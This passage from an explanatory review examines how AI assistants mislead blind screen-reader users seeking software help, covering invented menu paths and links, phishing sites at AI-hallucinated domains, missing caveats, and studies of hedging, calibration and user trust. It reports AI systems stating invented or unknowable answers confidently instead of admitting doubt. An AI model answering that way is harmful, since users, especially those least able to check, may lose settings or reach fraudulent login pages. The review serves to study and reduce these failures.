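The result shows that the trust real links earn can extend to fabricated ones. It doesn't show that people don't care about broken links, since only one link in an answer was bad, and a participant who never opened it had no way of knowing.

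Neither experiment focused on software instructions or on blind people. Li and Aral warn that results may differ for everyday tasks. Someone about to follow a set of steps may care less about a citation than someone reading about gun control, because they can also test the steps by trying them.

### Fraudulent sites at invented addresses

A fabricated link usually only wastes time. But a fraudster can register an invented site name and put up a site that imitates a real company, just as an attacker can register an invented package name.

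In *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*, the security company Netcraft asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models for the login pages of 50 brands. The models returned 97 different sites, of which 64 belonged to the right brand, 28 were unregistered or inactive, and five belonged to unrelated businesses. The test counted each site once, however often the models suggested it, so it doesn't support Netcraft's conclusion that more than one in three users could end up at a site the brand doesn't own. If the correct sites came up more often than the wrong ones, a user's risk would be lower. Netcraft also found a real case of the AI search engine Perplexity recommending a fake login page for a bank.

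Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, ran a much larger test on two low-cost models from 2025. The models produced 2.1 million addresses for 913 brands, and about 37% of them did not exist. The researchers had designed the questions to provoke mistakes, so this isn't the rate in ordinary use. About half of the nonexistent addresses were invented pages on real sites, and only the 10.8% that used an unregistered site name gave outsiders a new name to register.

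In several cases, someone registered a domain name weeks after the models had invented it and used it for fraud. Unit 42 treats this as evidence that criminals are exploiting the models' mistakes. But a fraudster could think of an obvious variation on a bank's name without AI, and in one case the fraudulent site existed 11 months before the models suggested its name. The report doesn't identify anyone who reached such a site through an AI answer. OECD's *AI-Hallucinated Domains Enable New Cyberattacks via Phantom Squatting* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, lists the harm as having already occurred, but it relies on the same research and so isn't independent confirmation.

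The risk is greatest when a link leads to a download or a login page. A fake page can copy the real one's title, headings and button labels, and would then sound the same through a screen reader. The address may be the only difference, and a user may have to listen to it letter by letter to notice a small change in spelling.

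## Missing, buried and uninformative caveats

An answer with no invented steps or links can still mislead if it leaves out a condition the advice depends on. Suppose Control+E has stopped centring text in Word for Windows, and the user asks an AI assistant for help. The assistant says to open Word's options, go to Customize Ribbon, activate the Customize button for keyboard shortcuts and then activate Reset All.

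All of these controls exist, and Reset All does restore Word's original shortcuts. But without caveats, the user can't tell whether the advice fits their situation or what they might lose by following it.

### Five kinds of caveat

| Kind of caveat | What it would add to the Word answer | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Version and platform | The steps are for the Windows desktop program | Someone using Word in a browser searches for a button that isn't there |
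| Precondition | The user must first select the template or document that contains the changed shortcut | Word resets a different set of shortcuts, and Control+E still doesn't work |
| Risk of damage | Reset All deletes every custom shortcut stored there | The user loses shortcuts they rely on |
| Uncertainty | A changed shortcut is only one possible cause | The user goes through the whole procedure when another program has taken over the keystroke |
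| Standing notice | AI can make mistakes | Very little changes, because the notice doesn't identify which part of the answer to check |

The missing precondition can also make a correct step look fabricated. Word disables Reset All when the selected template has no custom shortcuts, and the Tab key normally skips disabled buttons. A sighted user would see the greyed-out button, but a screen reader user might tab through the whole dialog without hearing its name and conclude that the assistant had made it up.

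Sometimes a dangerous step needs a safer replacement as well as a warning. The same dialog lets the user assign Control+E again without affecting any other shortcut, so the assistant should have suggested that first.

### Buried on forums, missing from AI answers

The blind people Kodandaram and colleagues interviewed had different problems with caveats on forums and in AI answers.

Forum threads often included caveats, but people missed them. In an NVDA thread about the email program eM Client, reproduced in the paper, a possible solution comes first, and crucial caveats and conflicting replies appear only after several posts on other topics. A caveat can also be in the middle of a reply. One man said that a remark about versions "doesn't sound like the main point", so he might not realise it was a warning.

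People complained that AI assistants left out caveats altogether. Answers omitted preconditions, such as the version the user needed, and presented guesses as facts. Long answers also buried the steps. They may bury caveats too, but the interviews don't show that.

A forum can fix a buried caveat by moving it to a better place, but an AI assistant that leaves one out first has to include it, and the extra text may make the steps even harder to find.

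Nine of the 14 participants wanted AI tools to be open about their limitations. One suggested labels such as "This is for JAWS 2021". Another said, "If it doesn't know, it should just say so."

### A test of usefulness

A caveat about uncertainty is informative only if it appears more often with wrong answers than with right ones. Suppose 30 of 100 answers are wrong, and the assistant adds "I'm not sure about this" to 60% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones.

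| | Wrong answers | Right answers | Chance that the answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the caveat | 18 | 14 | 18 out of 32, or 56% |
| Without the caveat | 12 | 56 | 12 out of 68, or 18% |

Before hearing the answer, the user could only assume a 30% chance of error. A caveat raises that chance to about 56%, and an answer without one lowers it to about 18%. If the assistant added the same caveat to all 100 answers, the chance would stay at 30%.

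The general rule uses odds, which here are 30 wrong answers to 70 right ones:

new odds of error = old odds × (share of wrong answers with the caveat ÷ share of right answers with it)

In the example, the caveat is three times as common among wrong answers as among right ones, so seeing it raises the odds that an answer is wrong from 30:70 to 90:70. A caveat on every answer is equally common in both groups, so the odds stay at 30:70.

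An assistant can be more or less ready to express doubt. With the same 30% chance of error, different habits would give these results.

| The caveat appears with | Chance of error with it | Chance of error without it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of wrong answers, 2% of right ones | 81% | 26% |
| 60% of wrong answers, 20% of right ones | 56% | 18% |
| 90% of wrong answers, 60% of right ones | 39% | 10% |

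If an assistant rarely expresses doubt, a caveat is a strong warning, but the absence of one is only slightly reassuring. The more often it expresses doubt, the weaker each caveat is as a warning and the more reassuring its absence.

The results also depend on how hard the questions are. If 60% of answers about obscure screen reader commands were wrong, and the caveat still appeared with 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, 43% of answers without it would be wrong. A user who had learned to trust answers without a caveat when asking about Word could be badly misled about JAWS.

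Other kinds of caveat need a slightly different test. A version label can appear on every answer and still be useful, because the version it names varies and the user can compare it with their own. A warning about damage is useful if it appears more often with dangerous steps than with harmless ones. If every step has a warning, the user can't tell that Reset All is the step to worry about.

### Stated confidence and accuracy

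An assistant needs some estimate of how likely it is to be wrong to add useful caveats about uncertainty. The best recent models can provide one when asked. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by requiring 15 models to answer 200 multiple-choice questions and state the probability that each answer was right.

Some questions required mathematics or spatial reasoning. Others were about isolated facts, such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter book. A quarter were about details, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a certain day, that nobody could know without direct access to a particular object or event.

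The researchers scored each answer with the Brier score, a standard measure of probability estimates:

score = (stated probability − result)²

The score is the squared difference between the model's stated confidence and the result, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. An answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Random guesses among the four options, each given 25% confidence, would average 0.1875.

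Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both averaged 0.103, and a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than they would have by guessing at random and honestly giving each guess a 25% chance of being right. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, at 0.367, although it was one of Google's newest models in the test. Larger models did better than smaller ones of the same generation, so people who use a small, cheap model may get much less reliable estimates.

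The score rewards right answers as well as honest estimates, so it doesn't measure self-knowledge alone. Unlike how-to questions, the test questions also gave the models four options to choose from. More importantly, the researchers asked for a probability every time. An assistant that can give a good estimate when asked may still not mention its doubts in an ordinary answer.

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) tested a newer model, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, on much harder questions. The model selected 100 unsolved math problems in geometric analysis, each of which it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The researchers excluded 13 after an audit and had the model attempt the other 87.

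The model's estimates had an AUROC of 0.714. If someone picked at random one problem it had settled and one it hadn't, the settled one would have the higher estimate about 71% of the time, compared with 50% if the estimates were meaningless. The model could therefore tell the problems apart to some extent before it started work, an ability that a useful caveat requires. This result doesn't show whether it could do the same for menu paths.

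### Hedging phrases

Assistants usually express doubt in words, such as "I think" or "probably", which are less reliable than the best models' numerical confidence estimates. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested 13 models on 11 sets of questions and told them to use a hedging phrase when uncertain. They estimated a model's actual confidence by having it answer the same question several more times and checking how often the new answers contradicted the original.

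They then calculated the average confidence behind each phrase. If a model used "probably" consistently, its average from one set of questions should predict its confidence when it used the word in another set. Within the same set, these predictions were off by 8 to 16 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Between different sets, they were off by 12 to 29 points. For GPT-5, the error rose from 11 points to 26.

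Models also had similar levels of confidence when they used different phrases. For most models, ranking the phrases by confidence gave roughly the same order from one task to another, but much of that consistency came from sentences with no hedge. When Liu and Cohan excluded those sentences, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for the open model Qwen3-32B. Whether a model hedges therefore seems a better clue to its confidence than which phrase it chooses.

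This measure of confidence doesn't show whether the answer is right. A model that invents the same menu path every time would count as highly confident.

Readers treat similar phrases very differently. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on answers that began in different ways.

| Opening words | How often people relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
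| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The percentages are all multiples of four, so each may come from only about 25 responses, and small differences mean little. But "pretty sure" and "pretty confident" are 32 points apart, and Liu and Cohan's results give little reason to think that models use such phrases consistently enough to justify that gap. A few fixed phrases with clearly different meanings would probably be safer than a wide variety.

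### How people respond to hedges

In the most detailed experiment, reported in *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. They could also open the sources it listed or search the web themselves.

One group saw answers without hedges. For two other groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or in impersonal wording ("It's not clear, but..."). A fourth group had no AI answers.

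| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% (without seeing its answers) | 74.2% |

First-person hedges made people agree with the AI less often and answer more accurately. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects, which could be due to chance. Even with hedges, people did no better than those who had no AI, but the AI was wrong half the time, which limited how much it could help.

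Kim and colleagues chose at random which answers to hedge, so hedges were no more likely to appear with wrong answers than with right ones, which makes them uninformative by the test above. They seem to have worked by making people more careful in general. In the group with first-person hedges, people got 75.7% of questions right when the AI's answer had a hedge and 73.6% when it didn't. Both figures are well above the 63.9% for the group that never saw a hedge, although the estimates come from separate statistical models and aren't exactly comparable.

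General caution was useful in this experiment because the AI was often wrong. When its answer was wrong, a first-person hedge raised people's accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0%. When its answer was right, the hedge lowered their accuracy from 92.2% to 89.2%. If those effects were the same at other error rates, hedges added at random would help only when more than about 26% of answers were wrong. With an AI that was wrong 10% of the time, they would make people slightly less accurate. For impersonal hedges, the break-even point would be about 43%. These are rough figures from an exploratory analysis, but they show why a result from an unreliable AI may not apply to a more accurate one.

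The experiment may also suggest that a standing notice can make new users more careful, even though it contains no information about any particular answer. But Kim and colleagues didn't test such a notice, and their participants saw hedges on only some answers, which may have made the hedges more noticeable.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) studied hedges that matched the model's confidence. The researchers first measured how well models and people could tell right answers from wrong ones. For a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the models had assigned a higher probability to the right one about 75% to 78% of the time. People who read the models' ordinary explanations rated the right one higher only about 59% to 60% of the time. The researchers call this difference the discrimination gap. They also found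 a calibration gap, in which people's confidence in the answers was further from the true accuracy than the models' own confidence was.

In a second experiment, the researchers began answers with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and people adjusted their confidence accordingly. When the researchers looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's confidence, both gaps were smaller. They calculated this from existing ratings and did not test the matched wording on a new group. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now out of date, but the finding about readers may well still hold.

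Better wording did not make people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. They could recognise a doubtful answer but usually didn't know enough to replace it. Someone with a software problem may likewise know that a menu path is doubtful without knowing the right one. They can still act on the warning by copying their settings before they try the path, or by asking someone else first.

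Neither experiment was about software instructions or designed for screen reader users. Kim and colleagues' participants could search the web, and reported doing so for 34.1% of answers with a first-person hedge and 23.0% of those without. If checking takes much longer, people may be less willing to do it, or may abandon the answer.

### Questions that a video cannot answer

Researchers have also tested whether AI systems admit doubt to blind users, though with pictures and videos instead of software questions. Karamolegkou, Nikandrou and colleagues (2025), including Anders Søgaard of the University of Copenhagen, published this research in *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users*. Hildebrandt (2026) describes it in *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it*.

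The researchers surveyed 106 people with visual impairments, who often said they struggled to check whether AI descriptions were correct. They then wrote 882 questions about 98 videos recorded by blind and low-vision people. A third of the questions had no answer in the video. In one example, someone asks what is written on a parcel. The video doesn't contain enough information to tell, but the model answers "Amazon".

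Seven models scored between 7.7% and 17.7% on the unanswerable questions, and between 56.0% and 78.2% on questions about the appearance or number of objects.

The test may exaggerate the problem. Its instructions for writing unanswerable questions included forms such as "Is there an X in the image?", and the only correct reply was that the video didn't contain enough information. The test may therefore have given a low score to a plain "No", which is a reasonable answer if no such object is visible. The models were also small, free models from 2024, so the scores can't be applied to current products.

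In a follow-up experiment, the researchers told the models to reply "Not enough information" when the video didn't contain the answer. All seven did better on the unanswerable questions, but most still scored 50% or less. Two improved dramatically, but they also began to give that reply when the answer was in the video. The table of hedging habits shows the same trade-off, in which expressing doubt more often flags more errors but makes each expression of doubt less informative.

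Søgaard told Hildebrandt that "the most difficult questions receive the most confident answers", but the experiment measured whether the models gave an answer, not how confident the answer sounded. It supports the narrower claim that these models usually answered when they should have said they couldn't.

### Where to put a warning

No study seems to have compared positions for caveats in AI answers. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues and by Steyvers and colleagues, the hedge always came at the start, so those experiments don't show whether a hedge at the end would work as well.

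Technical writers conventionally put caveats before the instructions they apply to. In the DITA format, preconditions come before the steps, and a step can include a warning before its command. This order matters for an action such as deleting files, which the user may be unable to undo.

The order of steps and warnings matters even more to a listener. A sighted person can see a warning below a step before pressing anything. A screen reader user may listen to one step, switch to the program to carry it out, and return to the answer for the next. If the warning about Reset All comes after the step, they may delete their shortcuts before hearing it.

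Putting every caveat at the top isn't ideal either, because the user may have forgotten the warning by the time they reach the dangerous step. It makes more sense to give the version first, so that people with a different version can stop listening, and to put each warning immediately before the step it concerns. A better answer to the Word question might be:

> These steps are for Word on Windows. I'm not sure that a changed shortcut is the cause.
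>
> 1. Press Alt+F, then T, to open Word's options.
> 2. Go to Customize Ribbon and activate the Customize button for keyboard shortcuts.
> 3. Under "Save changes in", choose the template or document that contains the changed shortcut.
> 4. Warning: the next button deletes all the custom shortcuts stored there. To continue, activate Reset All.

The precondition is now its own step, so the user doesn't have to remember it. The last step includes the word "Warning" because a red box or an exclamation mark may mean nothing through a screen reader. *More Than Just Access* (2026), a study of blind and low-vision people's use of generative AI, similarly recommends that AI tools announce low confidence explicitly instead of relying on visual cues.

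### Do more caveats make answers worse?

One objection to caveats is that they make answers longer and people learn to ignore them. The complaints about buried steps support the point about length. Similarly, a blind or low-vision participant in *Sighted by Default* (2025), a study of AI assistance with live video, called "exhaustive narration" useless if it didn't match their needs.

Long explanations can also create false confidence. Steyvers and colleagues compared long explanations, short ones and bare statements such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". People trusted longer explanations more but were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. An assistant that explains its doubts at length could therefore weaken its warning.

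These findings support shortening caveats rather than omitting them. The median length was nine words for the bare statements and between 64 and 115 words for the long explanations, depending on the model. In the improved Word answer, the three caveats outside the numbered precondition add 28 words, which take a little over eight seconds to hear at 200 words a minute. Someone with the web edition can stop after the first sentence.

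The second part of the objection, that people learn to ignore caveats, is plausible but harder to judge. Participants in Kim and colleagues' study answered only eight questions in one session, too little to show what happens after months of use. First-person hedges reduced people's willingness to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale, and one participant called the system "very non-committal". But those hedges were random, so people had good reason to find them unhelpful. Hedges that were usually justified might have a different effect.

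The usefulness test is a way to decide what to cut. A general reminder to "check that this works on your system" at the end of every answer takes up time and gives no information about that particular answer. Removing it would leave more room for a specific caveat, such as a version number.

Blind people also disagree about how much doubt they want to hear. Participants in *Sighted by Default* wanted AI systems to disclose uncertainty explicitly. *Misfitting With AI* (2024) studied how blind people deal with errors in AI image descriptions. Its participants had mixed opinions, and some didn't want to spend time finding out why the AI was wrong.

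*More Than Just Access* proposes a more cautious mode for high-stakes tasks, which the user could select or the system could turn on based on context. In software help, this mode would suit a question about resetting a screen reader better than one about centring text. It would add caveats to more right answers as well as more wrong ones, but eight seconds of unnecessary warning is a minor inconvenience compared with rebuilding a lost setup.

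## How users judge whether to believe an answer

When an answer has no useful caveat, the user has to decide from other signs whether to act on it. Researchers disagree about how well blind people do this, with some describing people who believe AI too readily and others describing people with long practice in doubting what they hear.

### Reliability, trust and reliance

Part of the disagreement arises because "trust" can refer to several different things. Reliability is how often the answers are right for a given kind of question. Trust is the user's belief that the assistant will help them. Reliance is what the user does, such as pressing the keys an answer names. Someone may rely on an assistant they don't trust because nobody else is available late at night.

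In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) distinguish two further steps that can come before reliance. Scepticism is realising that an answer may be wrong or need checking, and verification is checking it against another source. A user may doubt an answer, check it and still follow a wrong instruction because the check missed the error.

Calibrated reliance means following answers when they are right and not when they are wrong.

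| | The user follows the answer | The user doesn't follow it |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is right | The user gets the help they needed | Underreliance: the user misses help that would have worked |
| The answer is wrong | Overreliance: the user loses time or damages something | The user avoids the error |

Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, call trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Users with calibrated trust can still follow wrong answers and reject right ones if they have no way to tell them apart. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are right, and a user correctly believes that about 80% are. If the user follows 80 at random, they will on average follow 16 wrong answers and reject 16 right ones.

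Often the only way to check a software instruction is to try it. A participant in the experiment by Khurana and colleagues said, "Unless you apply the steps, you do not know". Trying a menu path that turns out to be wrong is therefore not always overreliance. It is overreliance if the user carries out a step that could do damage without checking it first, or keeps searching for a menu long after they have good reason to think it doesn't exist.

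### An experiment with PowerPoint and Excel

The most detailed evidence on trust in software help comes from the experiment in which a participant looked for PowerPoint's Zigzag option. None of the 16 participants was an AI expert. Seven often used PowerPoint and Excel, and the rest used them occasionally. Ten knew ChatGPT, but none had used it for tasks like these.

Each participant did four tasks, two with each of two assistants that ran on GPT-4. One assistant imitated ordinary ChatGPT. The other, SoftAIBot, also retrieved passages from the software's documentation and suggested better ways to word questions. The tasks were hard, such as building an animated project timeline in PowerPoint or predicting sales from income in Excel.

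| | ChatGPT, PowerPoint | SoftAIBot, PowerPoint | ChatGPT, Excel | SoftAIBot, Excel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the guidance, as rated by the researchers | 37.5% | 64.4% | 45% | 65.7% |
| Average share of the task completed | 35% | 45% | 40% | 55% |
| Participants who judged the help accurate | 8 of 16 | 12 of 16 | No count | No count |
| Participants who trusted the assistant | 4 of 16 | 14 of 16 | No count | No count |

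Nobody finished a task. Yet half the participants judged ChatGPT's help with PowerPoint accurate, although the researchers rated its accuracy at only 37.5%.

Khurana and colleagues' figures don't fully support their conclusion that users could not recognise the difference in accuracy between the two assistants. The gap between 8 and 12 people could be due to chance, but a study of 16 people can easily miss a real difference. For PowerPoint, far more people also trusted SoftAIBot than ChatGPT, a statistically significant difference. (A caption in the paper says most users trusted both, which contradicts the count of four.) Participants apparently had some sense of which assistant was better, even though many overrated the help they got.

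Nobody finished, perhaps because of limited time as well as bad guidance. The researchers designed each task to take at least eight minutes, and the whole session, including questionnaires and an interview, lasted about an hour. They had also built SoftAIBot, so outside experts would have been better raters of the two assistants.

The percentages are for assistants of GPT-4's generation, and current assistants may well do better. The reasons participants gave for believing the answers are more likely to still apply.

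### Why wrong answers seemed right

Thirteen participants thought both assistants gave relevant help because, unlike Siri or Google, they always responded with something that matched the question. But a model that guesses will also answer every time. When a search for a setting finds nothing, the user learns that the setting may not exist, a clue they lose when an assistant invents a menu path instead.

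The format of the answers also increased trust. Fourteen participants assumed that SoftAIBot was right because its answers were well formatted, and one praised its "baby steps". Their trust was partly justified, since the assistant they preferred was also the more accurate one in this experiment. But ChatGPT also used numbered steps, including in the Zigzag answer, so numbering doesn't show that the steps are real.

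Participants also blamed themselves. When the instructions were wrong, ten of them could not match them to the program's menus and felt it was up to them to make the instructions work. The person who had looked for Zigzag said, "I [will] doubt myself before doubting AI." Khurana and colleagues treat this as misplaced trust, but the option exists in desktop PowerPoint, so the participant may have missed it.

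Only three participants recognised that the assistants didn't always give factual information. One of them compared the assistants unfavourably with the programming site Stack Overflow, where he could judge the source of an instruction before trying it.

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with newer assistants. *Do It For Me vs. Do It With Me* (2025), a later study by the same group, instead compares assistants that do a task for the user with ones that guide the user through it.

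Other research supports parts of the explanation. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which people choosing a car were more satisfied with an AI search tool than with ordinary search, even when it led them to less accurate decisions. In another experiment, explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Participants in *VizCopilot* (2025), a study of workplace chatbots, were less likely to check an answer when their question "felt" simple, and that feeling was often mistaken. A question such as "Where is the setting for this?" also feels simple, but the answer may depend on the version, the platform and the screen reader.

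### Blaming oneself for a missing control

Blind users have more reason than sighted users to wonder whether a failure is their own fault. In interviews for Adnin and Das (2024), in *I look at it as the king of knowledge*, a man they call Ethan said, "If I get a bad response, I gave it a bad prompt." — 

an assumption that other participants shared. When an image description was wrong, their first thought was that they had taken a poor photo. The six people interviewed for Sakib, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users*, often reacted the same way, and one summed it up as "garbage in, garbage out".

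Those examples mostly concern photos, but the same thing happens with software. In the study by Kodandaram and colleagues, the man who was given wrong JAWS steps went through them two or three times because he thought he had missed something.

His first repetition was reasonable. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of menu instructions are wrong and that a wrong one always fails. Suppose also that a sighted user overlooks a control that does exist 10% of the time, and a screen reader user 40% of the time. If *f* is that chance of overlooking it and *n* is the number of failed tries, then

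chance that the instruction is wrong = 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × *f*ⁿ)

| Failed tries | Sighted user | Screen reader user |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 38% |
| 2 | 96% | 61% |
| 3 | Over 99% | 80% |

After one failure, the sighted user should suspect the instruction, but for the screen reader user the instruction is still more likely to be right than wrong. The screen reader user needs three failures to be slightly surer that the instruction is wrong than the sighted user was after one, and each try probably takes longer.

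The calculation assumes that each try is an independent chance to find the control. If the control is there but has no label, the user will miss it every time, and further tries won't show whether it exists.

Self-blame also prevents people from learning how reliable an assistant is, because someone who blames themselves for each failure has no reason to lower their opinion of the assistant, however often it is wrong. Some people don't assign blame at all. *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can* (2026) cites earlier research in which some visually impaired people said that if a navigation aid made an error, they would put it away without deciding whether it was at fault.

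### What blind users say they go by

Adnin and Das interviewed 19 blind people in early 2024 about chatbots and the image description tool Be My AI. Participants also shared their screen and their screen reader's speech while demonstrating how they used a chatbot. The researchers identified four factors that affected whether people checked an answer. Most of their examples are not about software, but the factors apply to it too.

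| Factor | What the user considers | Software example |
|---|---|---|
| Context | What the answer is for | Preparing a document for an employer or for personal use |
| Stakes | What a mistake would cost | Resetting a screen reader or centring some text |
| Verifiability | How easy the answer is to check | A command in the official manual or the position of an unlabelled icon |
| Believability | Whether the answer sounds right | A menu name that fits or contradicts what the user knows |

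These factors can conflict. People may check a believable answer because a mistake would be serious, or accept a slightly doubtful one because no sighted person is available to help. As a result, people may accept the answers that are hardest to check without checking them.

Plausibility is a weak test of an answer when the user doesn't know the subject. One participant doubted Be My AI's description of a guide dog as a Rottweiler because she knew the breed is uncommon for guide dogs. Someone new to a program has no such knowledge of its menus.

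Many participants also had mistaken ideas about how the tools work. Most thought chatbots looked up answers on the internet, including some who used ChatGPT 3.5, which could not. Others thought the tool searched an enormous database by keyword. One woman called ChatGPT "the king of knowledge" and reasoned that if it didn't know something, she wouldn't find the answer anywhere.

Either idea makes an invented menu path more convincing, because a user who thinks the tool looks things up will assume it found the path somewhere. Participants with these ideas thought the tools were best at straightforward factual questions, but models are prone to inventing isolated facts. The idea of an internet search is closer to the truth now that many assistants can search the web, but Amani and colleagues found that these assistants often answer without searching.

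Knowing how chatbots work didn't necessarily make people sceptical. Four participants knew that chatbots produce text by predicting words. One of them, Kevin, expected ChatGPT to be right about "high-level details" 90% of the time, and another, Adam, said 99.999%. Kevin's estimate may have been reasonable for broad questions. But 99.999% would mean one error in 100,000 answers, which Adam could not have established by using ChatGPT five or six times a day.

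Tang, Abdolrahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Everyday Uncertainty*, describe a more sceptical group. They interviewed 20 blind screen reader users between April and September 2024 and found that many expected errors from AI and sighted helpers from the start. They call this attitude "everyday uncertainty" and attribute it to long experience of inaccessible information, imperfect tools and help that varies in quality.

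These participants often found a use for answers they didn't fully believe. One man asked ChatGPT to outline an article, then read the article anyway. Another estimated that half the links Gemini gave him were wrong or dead, but he used its answers to find keywords for a web search. The same method could help someone who doesn't know a program's name for a feature, because the assistant's menu path may be wrong but still contain the right term to search for.

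### How often people say they check

Sighted people don't always check either. Ryser and colleagues surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, in December 2024 and January 2025. Of the 187 who used AI chatbots, 38% said they always verified the information, 51% selectively and 11% never. Like the blind interviewees, many checked more carefully when a mistake would matter.

Other surveys give a different impression. In a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, cited by Ryser and colleagues, 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy. That figure could include people who check selectively, so the wording of the question may explain much of the difference. The smaller survey also recruited largely through a university's communication channels and LinkedIn, so its participants may be more careful than most people.

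No survey seems to have asked blind and sighted users the same question. The interviews suggest that blind people also check selectively, but they can't show whether blind people check more or less often than others.

### Too trusting, or practised sceptics?

The evidence that blind people trust AI too much comes mainly from studies of image tools. In *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors*, Hong and Kacorri (2024) gave 12 blind and low-vision people a phone app that identified 15 grocery items, such as cans and spice jars. When participants tried to tell whether the app was wrong, they caught half of its errors on average. On a second attempt they decided faster and felt less certain that the app was right, but they didn't catch significantly more errors.

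*How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week study in which 20 blind and low-vision people used an app based on GPT-4o that described photos and answered questions about them. They rated its trustworthiness 3.76 out of 5 on average, although 22.2% of its answers to their questions were incorrect. Some of the errors were dangerous and hard to notice, such as giving a medication dose as 200 mg instead of 100 mg.

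The trust score of 3.76 out of 5 doesn't correspond to any particular error rate, so what looks like overtrust may not be. The app's initial descriptions of photos were also very accurate, averaging 2.9 out of 3. In an earlier study by the same group, an older model averaged 1.96 out of 3, and participants gave it a trust score of 2.43 out of 4. Participants therefore trusted the more accurate system more, as they should. To find out whether people trusted individual answers appropriately, the researchers would have to compare the ratings for right and wrong answers.

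The evidence for scepticism comes mainly from interviews. Participants in *More Than Just Access* used their own judgement and preferred a person's help for financial and medical questions. In *Say It My Way* (2026), a study of blind people asking AI about images, participants trusted the AI less when it told them where something was, and they checked its descriptions more often than text it read aloud. A participant in the study by Chen and colleagues had been misled by other assistants and at first doubted AskEase, but came to trust it after it repeatedly gave helpful answers.

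Both views can be right, because people can be sceptical without being able to spot errors. Hong and Kacorri's participants became less certain without getting better at finding mistakes. Interviews probably also make people seem better at finding errors than they are, because they can't describe errors they never noticed.

Users can test an answer carefully and still not discover that it is wrong. In the study by Tang and colleagues, a blind member of the research team used Be My AI to examine a heating panel. He switched its buttons on and off and reworded his questions to see whether the answers were consistent. He learned that the details were wrong only when he checked with his partner. For example, Be My AI had described the power button as green when it wasn't lit. He called this a "turning point" and concluded that he couldn't fully trust the results.

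The evidence suggests that many experienced blind users know AI makes mistakes but often can't tell which answers contain them. Telling these users to be more sceptical would do little to help them identify those answers. New users may be different, since *Say It My Way* cites earlier reports that people tend to accept answers without checking until they learn what errors to expect. But the evidence about new users comes mostly from image tools, where users often have no way to check an answer, whereas a wrong menu path fails when the user tries it.

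### Does stated scepticism predict behaviour?

How much people generally trust chatbot answers is a poor guide to whether they say they check them. Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, surveyed 153 people, most of them young students who often used chatbots. Of these, 67.3% agreed that they double-checked information before acting on it, and 36.6% agreed that they generally trusted the answers. The correlation between the two was 0.01, meaning almost no linear relationship.

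A weak relationship is still possible. When Pyae excluded five people who had given the same response to every question, the correlation was −0.12, which could be due to chance. The survey also used a single question for each attitude or habit, and it relied on people's own reports of their checking.

People's accounts of their own checking may also be unreliable. Some people who told Ryser and colleagues that they always verified answers also admitted to accepting AI summaries uncritically. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, participants seldom even looked at the addresses of cited sources.

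Researchers rarely measure every step between doubting an answer and acting on it. All 18 studies in the table by Blanchard and colleagues examine reliance, six examine verification and only two examine scepticism. The reviewers recommend recording behaviour, such as whether people consult a source or revise an answer, instead of depending on self-reports.

Nobody seems to have compared how sceptical blind people say they are of software instructions with how they act on them. Researchers could ask participants how much they trust an assistant, then give them a mixture of right and wrong instructions. The researchers would need to record whether participants doubted each instruction before trying it, how many times they tried it, and what they concluded when it failed. A participant who doubted a wrong instruction but tried it once, safely, would count as careful rather than overreliant.

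### Which cues deserve weight

The usefulness test for caveats also applies to other cues, and several that users mention fail it or pass only weakly.

| Cue | Value as evidence |
|---|---|
| The answer names a version or screen reader | Good for ruling an answer out if it doesn't match the user's; weaker support if it does |
| Earlier answers about the same software worked | Good if there were many and the questions were similar |
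| The answer contradicts something the user knows | Good reason to doubt it, if the user's knowledge is current |
| Confident tone | Poor, because models can sound equally sure when they are wrong |
| Exact names and plenty of detail | Poor, though exact names make an answer easier to test |
| Numbered steps and tidy formatting | Poor, because invented steps can look the same |
| The question seems simple | Poor, because people often misjudge this |

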